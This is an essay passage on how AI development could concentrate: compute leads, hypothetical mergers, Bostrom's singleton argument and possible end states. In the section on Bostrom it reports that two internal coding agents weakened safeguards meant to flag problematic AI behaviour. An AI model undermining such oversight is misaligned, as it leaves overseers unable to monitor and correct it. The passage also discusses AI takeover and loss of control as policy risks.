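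The lag itself can grow only if the leader has an advantage that the follower will still lack when it reaches the same point. That advantage could be more compute, or a best model that the leader uses internally while selling a weaker one. The lag tends to shrink when a follower can train on the leader's outputs, hire its staff or rent its coding agents, because the leader did not have that help at the same stage. Anthropic's reason for its redactions suggests that it considers its methods both valuable and easy for others to use.

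Nothing so far shows that leads are lengthening. Anthropic has the best-documented speed-up, but it lost ground to OpenAI in the same quarter that METR was examining it. OpenAI had the largest known computing fleet at the end of 2025, but Anthropic had caught up with it in sales by the middle of 2026. The open-weight gap has widened a little, as it would if frontier progress were accelerating, but a slight change over a few months is weak evidence. If METR's estimate is right, the loop had been running at that strength for less than a year, so its effect on rankings may not have appeared yet.

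### What pooling would do to a lead

A single merger could give one developer a lead that competition has not produced. In a hypothetical example, developers A, B, C and D have 5, 4, 3 and 3 units of compute, so A, the leader, has 1.25 times as much as B. If A, B and C merged, the new developer would have 12 units, 4 times as much as D, the only other developer left.

With frontier compute growing fourfold a year, the formula used in the table gives

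12 × ln 1.25 / ln 4 ≈ 2 months before the merger,

12 × ln 4 / ln 4 = 12 months after it.

The HHI would rise from about 2,620 to 6,800. If the loop had doubled the pace of research by then, the one-year lead would equal two years of progress at the old pace.

The estimates for December 2025 are similar. OpenAI was less than a month ahead of Google in compute. If OpenAI and Anthropic had merged in 2023, as they discussed, and kept the same chips they had separately, the combined company would have been about five months ahead. A company combining OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic would have been 13 months ahead of Meta.

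These are leads in compute, and a merged laboratory might waste part of its advantage. If reorganisation and incompatible chips made A, B and C's 12 units worth only 8, the lead would be eight and a half months. The merged laboratory would also have to serve three sets of customers, and serving customers took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025. But it could stop running the same experiments three times. D would also keep adding compute. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Broadcom shipped TPUs with the capacity of 2 million H100s, more than OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025. Anyone who could buy a supplier's output for a few months could close a gap of this size.

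Proposals for a state-led merger matter so much for concentration because private mergers among the leading developers have failed and the gaps between those developers are small. A government that combined three of the leaders could produce a lead longer than any since GPT-4's.

### Bostrom's argument for a singleton

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the main argument that a world with several AI powers may end up with only one. He calls a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top a "singleton". It could be a dictatorship, a democratic world government or a superintelligent AI, so the term does not imply a good or bad outcome.

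Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) argues that whether one project could take control at the outset depends on how long the move from human-level AI to superintelligence takes. If it takes days, a project with a few months' lead could finish before anyone else starts, and might then be able to stop its rivals. If it takes decades, many projects will advance together. In between, either outcome is possible. Even a long lead may not be enough. The United States had the atomic bomb four years before the Soviet Union, for example, and did not use that time to impose a world government.

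Bostrom then argues that a singleton could still form after a multipolar start, in at least three ways. A second technological leap could give somebody another chance at a decisive lead. Large organisations could also gain an advantage from AI. Companies and states now become hard to run as they grow, partly because their members have goals of their own, but an organisation staffed by copies of one AI with the same goals would not have that problem and could keep absorbing smaller ones. Finally, the powers could unite by treaty to avoid wars and wasteful races, if AI made it possible to verify and enforce promises that states cannot trust now.

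He also sees a long historical trend from bands and chiefdoms towards larger political units, with a singleton as its natural end. The trend is weaker than it looks, since United Nations membership has grown from 51 at its founding in 1945 to 193 now, mainly because empires broke up.

The argument about copies depends on AI systems sharing their owner's goals. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. An organisation of millions of such agents might be harder to hold together than an organisation of people. The argument about a second leap is stronger because it assumes only that some later invention could matter as much as the first. Several developers would have to stay independent through every such change, while a singleton would have to form only once and then keep its rivals from returning.

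### What stands in the way of the last steps

Rival states are the biggest obstacle to only one developer being left worldwide. No American court or ministry can order Chinese laboratories to merge, and Beijing will not let a foreign company buy them. China's nuclear weapons would also make an attack on its AI programme extremely risky, however capable its models were. But China is short of compute, with about a twentieth of the world's chips and a falling share. It can keep copying frontier models at low cost, but it would struggle to match an American project that combined three leading developers, particularly if copying became harder.

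Open weights protect users better than they protect competition. Even if only one frontier developer remained, users could still download models about four months behind its own, judging by the gap in 2026. That would limit how much the developer could charge and how completely it could cut anyone off. But someone would still have to pay to train newer open models. The protection would also weaken as research sped up, because a four-month lag would mean a larger gap in capability.

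The leading companies' defences against a hostile takeover would not stop a merger that the people in charge wanted. At Anthropic, the seven co-founders are in charge until enough of them leave, when control passes to the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Its trustees would have nothing to gain from a high bid, but they might accept a merger they thought would make AI safer.

Shared suppliers can both prevent and aid consolidation. Nvidia, Broadcom and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, earn more and bargain better with several large customers than with one, so they have a reason to keep selling to developers that fall behind. But because nearly every developer depends on the same few companies, a government that could direct these companies' sales could determine which developers stay at the frontier without controlling the developers directly. The US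 already does some of this through export licences.

An agreement might avoid all of these obstacles. In June 2026, Anthropic supported a pause in development if several well-resourced laboratories at or near the frontier, in several countries, stopped under the same conditions. Such a pause would not eliminate any developer, but it would put one decision, whether to continue, under common control. It would be a small and possibly temporary version of Bostrom's treaty route, so the last steps of consolidation need not involve one party conquering the others.

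### Three possible end states

The table compares three points at which consolidation could stop. A bloc here is a group of allied states, such as the US and its partners or China and its partners.

| | A few firms | One developer per bloc | One worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it could come about | High costs, failures and ordinary competition | Governments pool their own developers | One bloc pulls far ahead, or the blocs unite by treaty |
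| HHI | 3,333 for three equal firms | 5,000 for two equal blocs | 10,000 |
| Who could serve a customer that one developer refused | The other firms | Only a developer in a rival bloc | Nobody |
| Who could bring back competition | New firms, or a government that breaks up old ones | Each bloc's government | Only the developer or whoever controls it |

Of the possible outcomes, a market with a few firms is closest to the situation in December 2026. It is also the easiest to reverse, because investors could fund a new developer if the existing ones became complacent, though this would cost tens of billions of dollars. It may not stay stable on its own. A single bankruptcy can reduce three firms to two, and each loss makes the next merger more tempting to a government worried about falling behind.

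If each bloc had one developer, the two might not be evenly matched. If they divided compute as ownership divides it now, with 5% in China and the rest elsewhere, the HHI would be about 9,050, compared with 5,000 for an equal split. People inside each bloc would have a single supplier that answered to their own government. The other bloc's developer could expose that supplier's failures, but few people would be allowed to use the foreign developer's systems or would trust them. Each government would fear that the other was about to pull ahead, and having only two parties might make it easier either to sign a treaty or to attack.

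To become the only one in the world, an AI developer would need either a lead so long that no state could resist it or the consent of states that now distrust one another. Neither condition was close to being met at the end of 2026, when the leading developers were weeks or months apart. This outcome would differ in kind from the other two, because outsiders can correct mistakes made under those. If a sole developer misused its position or lost control of its systems, there would be no other laboratory at the frontier to notice and no other government with the means to respond.
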